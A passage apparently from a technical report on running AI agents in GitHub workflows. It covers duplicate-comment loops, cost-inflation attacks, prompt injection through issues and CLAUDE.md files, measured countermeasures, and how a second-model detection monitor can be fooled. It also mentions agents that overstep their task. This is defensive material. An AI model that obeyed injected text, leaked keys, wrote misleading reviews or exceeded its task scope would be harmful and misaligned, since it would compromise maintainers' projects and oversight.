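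A single user action can start more workflow runs than a maintainer expects. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* gives the example of a workflow that runs when somebody opens or labels an issue. If a user opens an issue with two labels, GitHub starts three runs.

If the maintainer adds the word "once" to the instruction, the agent may still repeat its request. The model starts each run with no memory of earlier runs, so an agent that receives only the issue's title and body cannot tell that it has already asked. An agent that also fetches the comments may notice its earlier request and stay silent. It is also unclear whether "once" means once per issue or once each time the user rewrites the report.

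A more dependable fix is a short script that searches the comments for an earlier request before the agent starts. When the runs happen one after another, the first posts a request, and the other five find it and stop without paying for a model call. Workflows that use the job token all post as `github-actions[bot]`, so the script should look for both that account and a marker that identifies this particular request.

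The check can fail if two runs overlap. If somebody comments seconds after the issue opens, the second run may search the comments before the first has posted its question, so both runs post one. A lock prevents this by making the second run wait until the first has finished. On GitHub, a maintainer can create a lock with a concurrency group, a named group of runs or jobs that execute one at a time. Including the issue number in the group's name keeps runs for unrelated issues from delaying each other.

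| Version of the procedure | Requests if the six runs are consecutive | Requests if all six runs overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | Up to six | Up to six |
| With "once" | One to six, depending on what the agent reads | Up to six |
| With a check for an earlier request | One | Up to six |
| With a lock but no check | Up to six | Up to six, posted in turn |
| With a check inside a lock | One | One, if each run can see the earlier comment |

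The last cell has a condition because a new comment may take a moment to appear in GitHub's results. An operation identifier would solve this problem, but only if GitHub accepted one for comments.

The maintainer could also stop running this procedure on edits and comments, so that it runs once and makes one request. This is the simplest fix here, but it wouldn't suit an agent that also has to detect when the user supplies the missing steps.

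Repeated runs do little harm if the action is idempotent. Gemini CLI's *Automation and triage processes* describes a workflow that checks every open pull request every 15 minutes and adds a label if the pull request has no linked issue. The workflow runs 96 times a day, but an unchanged pull request still has only one label after all those runs.

An agent that runs continuously has the same problem if it restarts. CleverThis' *chore(agents): improve ca-continuous-pr-reviewer* reports that one pull request received at least eight identical reviews because the reviewing agents kept their list of finished work in memory and lost it at each restart. The fix tells the agent to look for an earlier review and skip the pull request if the code hasn't changed since, so it should review each version of the code only once. But CleverThis wrote this rule into the agent's prompt as pseudocode, so it works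 only if the model follows it.

### Output that starts another run

In the example, the agent posts its request as a comment, and comments trigger the workflow. If GitHub treated that comment like any other, the comment would start a seventh run. Without a check, that run might post another request and start an eighth, and so on until somebody noticed.

GitHub normally prevents this. When a workflow changes something with the job token, the resulting event does not start a new run. A workflow that pushes code with the job token, for instance, does not set off the workflows that run on pushes. GitHub lists these exceptions:

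- **Dispatch events** always start runs. These are explicit requests to start a workflow, called `workflow_dispatch` and `repository_dispatch`.
- **Pull requests** that a workflow opens, updates with new code or reopens create runs that wait for approval. Somebody with write access to the repository has to approve them before they start. Other changes to a pull request, such as labelling or closing it, still start nothing.

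GitHub announced the second exception in June 2026, in *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved*. Until then, the project's tests did not run on these pull requests, so maintainers could accidentally merge untested code. The exception may not apply to companies that host GitHub on their own servers, since GitHub's documentation for Enterprise Server 3.20 lists only the dispatch events.

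Whether a workflow's actions start other workflows depends on the credential it uses. GitHub illustrates this with two almost identical workflows that add a `triage` label to each new issue. Adding the label with the job token starts no other workflows, while adding it with a personal access token starts every workflow that runs when a label is added. A token from a GitHub App has the same effect as a personal access token.

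Maintainers may choose such a token so that tests run on an agent's pull requests without manual approval. However, this removes both protections, because runs no longer wait for approval and the agent's output can start the agent again. Some projects may not realise they are using such a token, because Claude Code Action uses an App token by default.

If the agent in the example used an App token, the check for an earlier request would still end the loop, because the seventh run would find a comment from an earlier run. It would be better to ignore events from the agent's own account before starting the model, which avoids paying for that run's model call.

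Ignoring comments from the agent's account isn't a workable way to prevent repeated replies if the agent posts through a person's account. *Claude Code Keeps Replying to Its Own PR Comments?* describes a report filed on 7 August as issue 84761 in Claude Code's repository. The article is credited to Mercer, a pen name used by Aident, a company that sells tools for agents. The report concerns a feature that monitors a pull request and responds to review comments. Claude answered a reviewer, the monitor presented that answer as new feedback, and Claude answered itself. The user saw this four times in one session, across two pull requests. Claude had posted through the user's account, so the author's name could not distinguish its replies from the user's comments.

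Claude's replies end with a standard label, and the workaround is an instruction in CLAUDE.md to ignore any comment that ends with it. Mercer points out that the model reads this instruction only after the monitor has started it, so each false alarm still uses a model call. As with other text markers, a reviewer could also end a genuine objection with the label, deliberately or by copying an earlier reply, and the agent would ignore the objection.

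Two conflicting workflows can loop even if their actions are idempotent, because repeating an action has an effect if the other workflow has undone it in between. In January 2026, according to commenters in a Hacker News thread copied on frontpage, an automated account in Google's Gemini CLI repository added and removed one label on issue 16728 thousands of times. One commenter attributed this to two conflicting workflows, not to a model's decisions: one workflow added the label, and the other removed it after wrongly treating the account as unauthorized to add it. These reports are second-hand, but the mechanism is plausible.

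### The gptme incident

The best-documented case of repeated comments involves Bob, an agent built on the open-source framework gptme. *How I Debugged My Own Spam* (Bob, 2026) describes a script that ran every 30 minutes and posted comments asking Greptile, an AI code reviewer, to review open pull requests. On 17 March 2026, one pull request received 34 of these comments in four hours, and another received 11 in 19 minutes. The account comes from Bob's own blog, and nobody outside the project appears to have checked it.

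The script checked for an earlier request, but its query failed once it exceeded GitHub's rate limit. The script then recorded the number of earlier requests as zero and posted another. Bob changed the value used after a failed query to 99, so that the script would act as if somebody had already asked.

A failed query can't explain the whole incident, because a script that runs every 30 minutes and posts once per run could produce only about eight comments in four hours, not 34, and at most one in 19 minutes. Bob ran several sessions at once and later found a second script that posted requests without using the shared check. Either could have contributed, but the blog doesn't explain the numbers.

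After the first repair, another pull request received eight unwanted comments. Two sessions had searched it at almost the same time, found no existing request, and each posted one. Bob added a lock, but it covered only the posting step. According to the earlier of the two posts, *Three Race Conditions and an Elegant Insight* (2026), several sessions could still finish the search before any reached the lock. They then posted duplicates one at a time. Three more comments appeared before Bob extended the lock to cover the search.

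Two further repairs concerned when the script should request a review from Greptile. Erik, a person working with Bob, pointed out that Greptile reviews new pull requests automatically, so the first request was unnecessary. In another case, Greptile acknowledged requests but never produced a review. The script treated a request as stale after 20 minutes and sent another, making seven in total. Bob set a limit of three attempts.

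The latest post reports only about 14 hours without a new incident, which is too short to show that the repairs worked. It is also weak evidence about how models follow written instructions, because ordinary scripts decided when to post. It is most useful to maintainers as a list of ways a check can fail even when the check is implemented in code.

Bob's lock would not work unchanged on GitHub Actions, because it was a file on a machine that Bob's sessions shared, and GitHub gives each job its own runner. A project there has to use a concurrency group or some other shared record.

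If an agent treats a failed check as "already asked", it may never send a necessary request. This matters little for a code review, since a later run can try again. For a security announcement, it would be safer to stop and alert a maintainer than to assume the announcement has or hasn't been sent.

### Locks that cover too little or too much

A lock within one workflow doesn't prevent duplicate work when two workflows do the same job. In March, worktrunk-bot (2026), an automated account that uses Claude, reported that two workflows had each opened a pull request to fix the same bug. One workflow sorts new issues, and the other responds when somebody mentions the agent. The proposed change is an instruction for a third agent, which reviews pull requests, to point out the overlap so that a person can choose between the two pull requests. Duplicates could still occur, because preventing them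 would require a lock that both workflows share.

Some projects instead tell agents not to repeat each other's work. CleverThis' *chore(agents): reduce redundant CI status reporting across agents* criticises one such rule, under which only one agent was supposed to post test results on a pull request. The agents had no shared record, so none could tell whether another had already posted. Under an earlier, more practical proposal, each agent would read the last five comments and post nothing if another had reported on the same commit within 15 minutes. This would stop most repeats, but two agents checking at the same moment could still both post.

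A lock can also stop work that should continue. A concurrency group can cancel the run in progress when a new one arrives, which saves money if the old run is reviewing outdated code. In a May pull request, aixaCode (2026) reports that Claude posted progress comments during a review, and each comment started another run of the same workflow. The workflow had a condition for skipping the new run's work, but GitHub applied the concurrency group before checking that condition, so the new run cancelled the review and then did nothing. aixaCode fixed this by attaching the group to the review job instead of the whole workflow, so runs that skip the job never join the group.

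### Repetition controls in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes several protections against runaway agents in GitHub Agentic Workflows. One is that the separate job that carries out the agent's requests normally acts as `github-actions[bot]`, so an issue or comment it creates does not start another workflow.

| Control | Setting | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
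| Concurrency groups | Runs of one workflow take turns, and each AI engine runs one agent job at a time | Repeats by runs that take turns but don't check for earlier work |
| Timeout | 20 minutes for the agent by default | Many short runs |
| Rate limit per user | One to ten runs per window, if the maintainer sets it | Requests spread over several accounts |
| Output limits | One agent assignment, one bot assignment and one dispatched workflow per run by default | A chain in which each run starts one more |

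The concurrency settings only partly solve the problem in the six-run example. Runs of the same workflow take turns, so two of them can't search the comments at once. The settings don't fully protect against two different workflows that can both ask for the steps, because the lock on the AI engine covers only the agent's job in each. The first workflow's agent may finish and release the lock before a separate job posts its comment, so the second agent finds no request when it searches. Bob's first lock had a similar gap between the search and the post.

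A rate limit would not help in that example either. GitHub's sample setting allows each user five runs an hour, but the person who reported the crash caused only three and each commenter caused one. By default, the limit also exempts anyone with write access, so it may not apply to a maintainer's personal token.

The output limits address a different danger, which is that one run starts several others. If each run starts *b* more, the number of runs in generation *n* is

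*R*ₙ = *b*ⁿ.

If each run starts three more (*b* = 3), five generations add 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 runs. GitHub's default of *b* = 1 keeps growth linear, but the chain can still continue indefinitely. Dispatch events are exempt from the job-token rule, so two workflows that dispatch each other could keep alternating. GitHub adds mandatory delays of five seconds between dispatches and ten seconds between agent assignments, which slow bursts of activity but don't end a loop.

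A maintainer can also end a series of repeated runs by using `stop-after` to prevent the agent's job from running after a set time, or by requiring a person to approve each dispatch. Approval is the stronger choice for a workflow that deploys software, but somebody has to be available to give it.

### Running up the project's bill

Every run costs money, so a stranger who can start runs can spend the project's money. Security researchers call this denial of wallet. Isbarov and colleagues tested it by opening pull requests with very long descriptions that led the agent to write very long answers. A request for more work isn't obviously hostile, and the attack worked on all four providers' workflows, even with models such as Claude Opus 4.7 that had refused the other requests placed in pull request descriptions.

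The cost follows from the length of the text. GitHub allows a description of 65,536 characters, which comes to about 22,100 tokens, the units in which providers charge for text. The researchers let the model write up to 32,000 tokens in reply. At Opus 4.7's prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, one exchange would cost

22,100 × $0.000005 + 32,000 × $0.000025 ≈ $0.11 + $0.80 = $0.91.

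The actual cost was $1.11 per hostile pull request because Claude Code Action resends the whole conversation with each step the agent takes, so the project pays for the long description more than once. Even when the agent refused, the run cost $0.32, almost all of it for reading. Training a model to refuse therefore lowers the cost by about 70% but can't eliminate it.

Isbarov and colleagues project that 100 such pull requests would cost $32 to $111 and use 400 minutes of runner time. They multiplied the cost of single runs rather than carrying out a campaign, so they don't know how soon GitHub's limits or a watchful maintainer would have stopped one. The sum would hardly matter to a large company but could matter to a volunteer project, and the attacker needs only a GitHub account. The projection assumes one run per pull request. If the workflow runs again whenever the contributor pushes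 new code, the attacker can trigger the charge repeatedly from a single pull request.

Controls on repeated runs reduce this risk to different degrees. Each hostile run used four minutes of runner time, so a 20-minute timeout would not have interrupted it. A limit of five runs an hour would still allow 120 a day, costing about $133 per account at $1.11 a run. *GitHub Removes PAT Requirement for Agentic Workflows* says that organisations can also cap the tokens used in each run. That limits the cost of one pull request, but the total still grows with the number of runs. Isbarov and colleagues suggest rejecting oversized text before the model starts, which would also block some large, genuine contributions.

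A spending limit on the provider key caps total spending, but once an attacker reaches it, the agent stops working for everyone who uses that key. Isbarov and colleagues describe another possible way to cause an outage, which is to repeatedly submit material the provider forbids until the provider suspends the project's key. They did not test this, for legal and ethical reasons, and rate its severity as low because maintainers would see the pull requests and could replace the key. They also warn that maintainers might mistake the failed runs for an ordinary technical fault, and that pull requests would go without automated review in the meantime.

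## Limits enforced outside the model

A maintainer can tell an agent to ignore any instructions it finds in issues, but this works only if the model complies. If the maintainer gives the agent a token without write access, GitHub rejects any attempt to write with it, regardless of the model's output.

Many of the vulnerable workflows that Wang and colleagues found relied on written requests to the model for protection. Their scanner, TaintAWI, doesn't count such a request as a guard, because the model reads it together with the hostile text.

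Telling an agent its limits still reduces accidents. In the experiments described earlier, agents overstepped less often when their instructions stated the limits of the task, and they made fewer duplicates when told to act exactly once. But an attacker can rewrite an issue and try again after each failure, so such instructions protect less well against attacks than against accidents.

### One proposed comment in GitHub Agentic Workflows

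GitHub Agentic Workflows, which compiles Markdown files into workflows, places several limits around the agent. GitHub's *Under the hood* explained the design in March 2026. In an ordinary job, every process shares one machine, and credentials are stored in variables and files that any process may be able to read. This makes scripts easy to combine, but it also lets an agent with a shell search for those credentials.

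Suppose a stranger's issue leads an agent to propose a comment containing a project key and a link to the attacker's website. The run passes through these stages, in the order that GitHub's *Security Architecture* gives:

1. One job checks whether the person who caused the event may start the workflow. The next job cleans the event's text. It disables mentions of users, removes links to sites outside a permitted list and turns the angle brackets of HTML tags into ordinary ones. A hidden HTML comment keeps its words, so the model can still read them.
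2. The agent starts in its own container. It can use programs installed on the runner, but it can't change most of the runner's files, and GitHub covers some folders with empty ones.
3. The agent's network traffic goes through a firewall that permits only listed domains, so the agent cannot send anything directly to the attacker's server.
4. The agent contacts the model through a proxy that holds the model key. It reads the issue through a gateway that holds the credentials for GitHub and other tools. Both run in separate containers, so a search of the agent's own container should find neither kind of credential.
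5. The agent proposes its comment. The tool it uses for this only saves the proposal, and nothing changes on GitHub.
6. When the agent finishes, an ordinary program searches its output files for the exact values of known secrets and masks them.
7. A detection job shows the output to a second model, which can stop the run.
8. A separate job with permission to write to issues takes over. The system checks that the workflow allows comments and that the agent has not proposed too many, and it removes unwanted links. The job then posts the comment.

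The fourth step should prevent the agent from obtaining the key, and the eighth should remove the link. A comment posted to falsely assure users that a bug had been fixed would be harder to stop, because it contains no secret or link and the workflow permits comments. Only the second model might catch it.

The fourth step addresses the weakness that let an agent in GitInject recover the Gemini key from the runner. But none of GitInject's five workflows ran on GitHub Agentic Workflows, so the study doesn't measure how well GitHub's design would have resisted its attacks.

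### The threat model and the three layers

GitHub assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, communicate over unintended channels and misuse the channels it has. Its design also accounts for an attacker who controls everything inside the agent's container, but not for one who has broken the hardware or the cryptography. The design does not cover side channels or covert channels, which leak information indirectly, for example through the timing of an operation.

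Limits enforced outside the model are meant to hold even if the model obeys every hostile instruction. GitHub divides them into three layers.

| Layer | What it does | What it relies on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substrate | Separates the agent, its tools and the keys | The runner's hardware and kernel, the container software, and the firewall, proxy and gateway | A flaw in any of these, which may also undo the other layers |
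| Configuration | Determines which parts run, how they connect and which token each receives | Correct settings and a correct compiler | A setting or token that permits too much |
| Planning | Divides the run into stages and controls what passes between them | A complete plan with suitable limits at each stage | A plan that permits a harmful change |

A project's own choices matter most in the configuration layer. GitHub can keep a token out of the agent's container, but the agent can still use whatever access the token gives the gateway. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* makes this point about GitLost, where a token for private repositories and permission to comment publicly were together enough to cause a leak.

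The protection for the model key has a similar weakness. GitHub warns that the proxy does not separately check which program in the container is calling the model, so hostile code there could run up the bill without obtaining the key. The cleaning step's size limit does little to control cost either, because it truncates text at 0.5 megabytes, and the descriptions used in GitInject's billing attack were well below that length.

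Files that an agent changes can also remain in a cache after its run ends. In GitHub's published job order, the agent's job saves its cache before the detection job starts. At Cline, a shared cache probably carried an attacker's files from the triage job to the release job. A maintainer should check whether any job with more authority restores files that the agent could have changed, even if detection blocked the agent's comment.

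### What has changed since March

In March, GitHub promised more controls based on who wrote a piece of content. Its documentation now describes integrity filtering, in which the gateway checks each item the agent fetches from GitHub and removes those below a chosen level of trust. The model never receives the removed items, and the system logs them as "filtered events".

GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* sets out the integrity levels. The highest, `merged`, covers merged pull requests and commits on the default branch. The next, `approved`, adds content from owners, members and collaborators, along with everything in a private repository. The two lower levels are `unapproved`, for other contributors, and `none`, for people with no history on the project. A project can also block individual users.

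Public repositories use `approved` by default. This is strong protection, but it would prevent an agent meant to sort strangers' issues, such as the Issue Clarifier from the first section, from fetching a newcomer's bug report. The maintainers would have to either lower the level, which exposes the agent to hostile issues again, or have a trusted reviewer promote each issue with an approval label. In a private repository, the `approved` setting doesn't filter anything out because every item already qualifies.

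The filter applies to content the agent fetches through the gateway. A workflow can also copy the triggering issue's text directly into the prompt, and that text goes through the cleaning step instead. A maintainer who relies on the filter should test from an outside account whether it covers both routes.

According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, by default, workflows that use the `pull_request` trigger ignore forks unless the maintainer lists the ones to accept. An outsider's CLAUDE.md therefore doesn't normally reach a reviewing agent by that route.

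The second default protects certain files from changes by the agent. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a fixed list of these files, including dependency lists, everything under `.github/` and the instruction files for the agent in use. This protection makes it harder for a hijacked agent to leave hostile instructions for later runs. According to one passage in the documentation, a change to a protected file fails with an error by default, but according to another, the system opens the pull request and requests a human review. A maintainer can avoid the uncertainty by choosing a policy explicitly.

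The list also varies by agent, with AGENTS.md added for Copilot and Codex, and CLAUDE.md for Claude. A project that runs both Claude and Codex should check that neither can rewrite the other's instructions.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* describes a preview mode for catching mistakes that involve no attacker. The mode simulates the agent's changes, so a maintainer can see how the agent interprets a vague instruction before it alters anything.

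### Which attacks each countermeasure stopped

Isbarov and colleagues tested several limits on live workflows. They used the nine GitInject attacks that arrive through pull requests, each of which had succeeded on at least one model, and five useful review tasks: finding a vulnerability, noticing missing tests, checking a security fix, spotting outdated documentation, and handling text that could be mistaken for a leaked secret. They ran every attack and task five times under each limit.

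| Protection | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Useful tasks completed (of 5) | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | All nine attacks |
| Checkout doesn't store the job token | 6 | 5 | Four misleading reviews, theft of the Gemini key, running up the bill |
| Restricted tools | 5 | 4 | Four misleading reviews, running up the bill |
| Markdown files removed from the checkout | 3 | 4 | One misleading review, one token theft, running up the bill |
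| The three protections above combined | 2 | 4 | One misleading review, running up the bill |
| Author filter alone | 0 | 4 | None of the nine |
| All four combined | 0 | 3 | None of the nine |

The first protection is a one-line setting that blocked no useful tasks. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses the checkout action, with or without an AI agent. It doesn't protect the Gemini key, which that action never handles.

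Restricting an agent's tools removes the shell commands it would use to find credentials. This stopped all the credential thefts in this test, but the researchers caution that an agent might still leave a malicious file for a later step to run. Restricting tools also can't prevent a misleading review, because an agent can write one without a shell.

Removing Markdown files stops every attack that depends on CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, but the agent also loses genuine documentation and the project's conventions. Instruction files in other formats would still reach the agent.

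The researchers recommend these three protections together as a baseline for projects that automatically review outside contributions. Together they block seven of the nine attacks but also prevent one of the five useful tasks. Five tasks are too few to establish how much useful work a real project would lose. Removing Markdown files would hinder an agent that mainly checks documentation more than one that checks code.

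#### Why zero attacks does not mean safety

The author filter admits only contributors on a trusted list. All nine attacks came from outside that list, so the filter rejected them before an agent could read them. The filter would not stop a hostile instruction file that a maintainer had already merged, and it might not stop hostile text that a trusted contributor copied from elsewhere.

The filter also blocks outsiders who mean no harm. With the filter in place, the agent completed four of the five useful tasks, but a project that wants the agent mainly for outside contributions could lose nearly all of the agent's value.

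The filter alone stopped every attack in the suite, so the other three protections had no further attacks to stop, and adding them caused one more task to fail. They could still limit the damage from hostile text that gets past the filter, but the suite contained no attack of that kind.

The counts therefore measure how many known attacks each protection stops, not how often a new attack would succeed. An attacker who knows that a project restricts its agent's shell can try to mislead the review instead. Five runs per attack could also be too few to reveal an attack that succeeds only occasionally, although this matters less for a filter that prevents the agent from starting.

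### Reviews that can only advise

Isbarov and colleagues also tested an agent that could give advice but not merge pull requests. All nine attacks still achieved their original goals, and the agent completed four of the five useful tasks. It could still publish a credential in its comment or leave a security flaw out of its review.

This restriction helps a project that previously let the agent merge changes on its own, because a person now makes the final decision. But that person may rely on a review that the attacker has influenced, such as the one in GitInject that passed the flawed token comparison.

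For projects still exposed to misleading reviews, the researchers suggest that a person examine changes the agent has approved. This helps only if that person reads the code and not just the agent's review.

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the maintainer decides whether the agent may request a merge. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated repository maintenance, lists merging a pull request as an experimental output. Staging the request leaves the decision to a person only if the project also requires someone to approve it.

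### Human approval

GitHub can require a maintainer to approve a run from an outside contributor before any job starts. Without approval, the agent never runs, so it cannot leak a key, write a misleading review or spend money. The approval step does not change what the agent reads or what it is allowed to do once it runs.

Isbarov and colleagues therefore treat approval as a different way of offering the service and give it no attack count. Wang and colleagues count it as a guard. These positions are compatible because Wang's group studied whether an outsider could reach an agent unaided, while Isbarov's group studied what happens once the agent is running.

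The value of approval depends on what the maintainer notices. A new CLAUDE.md file in the list of changes is fairly easy to spot. Text inside an HTML comment doesn't appear on the rendered page, and a false bug report may look like a real one. Maintainers who check every contribution closely enough to find these problems do much of the work the agent was supposed to save them.

A project can also require approval after the agent has proposed a change but before the change takes effect. The maintainer then has a specific comment or patch to judge, which is usually easier than predicting how a model will respond to an issue. However, by then the agent has already read the hostile text and used its credentials, and the project has already paid for the run. Approval can still block a bad release announcement, but it comes too late if the agent has already published a key in a log.

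GitHub says critical actions in Agentic Workflows can require human approval, and it advises maintainers to review AI-generated content before merging it. Approval works best for rare actions with serious consequences, such as a release. Requiring it for every label on a busy project would give maintainers a lot to read, even though a wrong label takes only seconds to correct.

### A second model as a check

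The detection job in GitHub Agentic Workflows looks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. By default, it gives a model the workflow's context, the agent's proposed output and any code changes. The model returns a yes or no for each of the three dangers, and a single yes blocks all the proposed changes. The system also blocks them if the detection job breaks down.

The model can issue a warning for less serious concerns. If the agent has proposed a pull request, the system then opens it but adds a review requesting changes, so a person has to look at it before it is merged.

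Ordinary software enforces the detection model's verdict, but an attacker may have influenced the text that the model reads. A hostile issue could lead the agent to write a comment that also misleads the detection model. By default, GitHub uses the same AI engine for the agent and for detection, which increases the chance that the same text will fool both. Maintainers can choose another engine for detection and add conventional scanners for leaked keys and vulnerable code, but they can also switch detection off.

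The second model runs in a separate job without write permission and can only pass, warn about or block the output. If an attacker gets it to pass harmful output, the limits on the type and number of changes still apply. A false alarm stops legitimate work, and a stranger might cause one deliberately to keep an issue from being handled.

GitHub's documentation gives no detection rate. The checking model in Anthropic's auto mode missed some overeager actions even though no attacker was trying to deceive it. A project that uses a second model to check output should therefore keep its other limits just as strict.

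A scanner can look for passwords by their format, but it may miss a paragraph from a private design document that looks like part of a helpful answer. A maintainer can add instructions about what counts as confidential, but the model may not follow them. It is safer to withhold access to the private repository.

### Matching controls to problems

Each control limits some of the four main problems: hostile text, excessive reach, over-scope actions and duplicates.

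| Control | What it limits | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Author check or integrity filter | Hostile text from outsiders | Text from trusted accounts and instructions already merged |
| Read-only token, with keys in separate containers | Excessive reach | Anything the agent can still read or use through the gateway |
| Network allowlist | Excessive reach | Leaks through comments and other permitted outputs |
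| Permitted types and numbers of changes | Over-scope actions, and some duplicates within a run | A permitted change with false content or the wrong target |
| Typed outputs with a fixed target | Hostile text and over-scope actions | A wrong value that the list permits |
| Model-based detection | Hostile text, leaked keys and malicious code | Anything the second model misses |
| Approval before the run | All four problems, if the maintainer withholds it | All four problems, once the maintainer grants it |
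| A check for earlier work inside a lock, or an operation identifier | Duplicates | A wrong action carried out once |

When an agent misreads a maintainer's vague instruction and does more than intended, a list of permitted changes is more useful than an author filter, which would let the instruction through. GitHub's maintenance guide lists outputs for labels, comments, issues and pull requests, but none for deleting branches. An agent limited to those outputs could misunderstand "clean up old branches" and recommend deleting the wrong ones, but it could not delete them. An agent allowed to close issues could still close the wrong one, but a limit of one per run would give maintainers a chance to notice before it closed many more.

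Staging changes also makes some duplicates easier to prevent. The agent has already finished when the separate job posts its comment, so it can't respond to a timeout from GitHub by posting again. Ordinary code posts the comment and can search for an earlier one first. GitHub's draft specification provides for a record of which workflow and run created each item, which the code can use in that search. If the job fails after posting and a maintainer reruns the whole workflow, the agent may write a new version of the same comment. Unless the posting code checks for the first version, it could post the second as well, because the limit is one comment per run.
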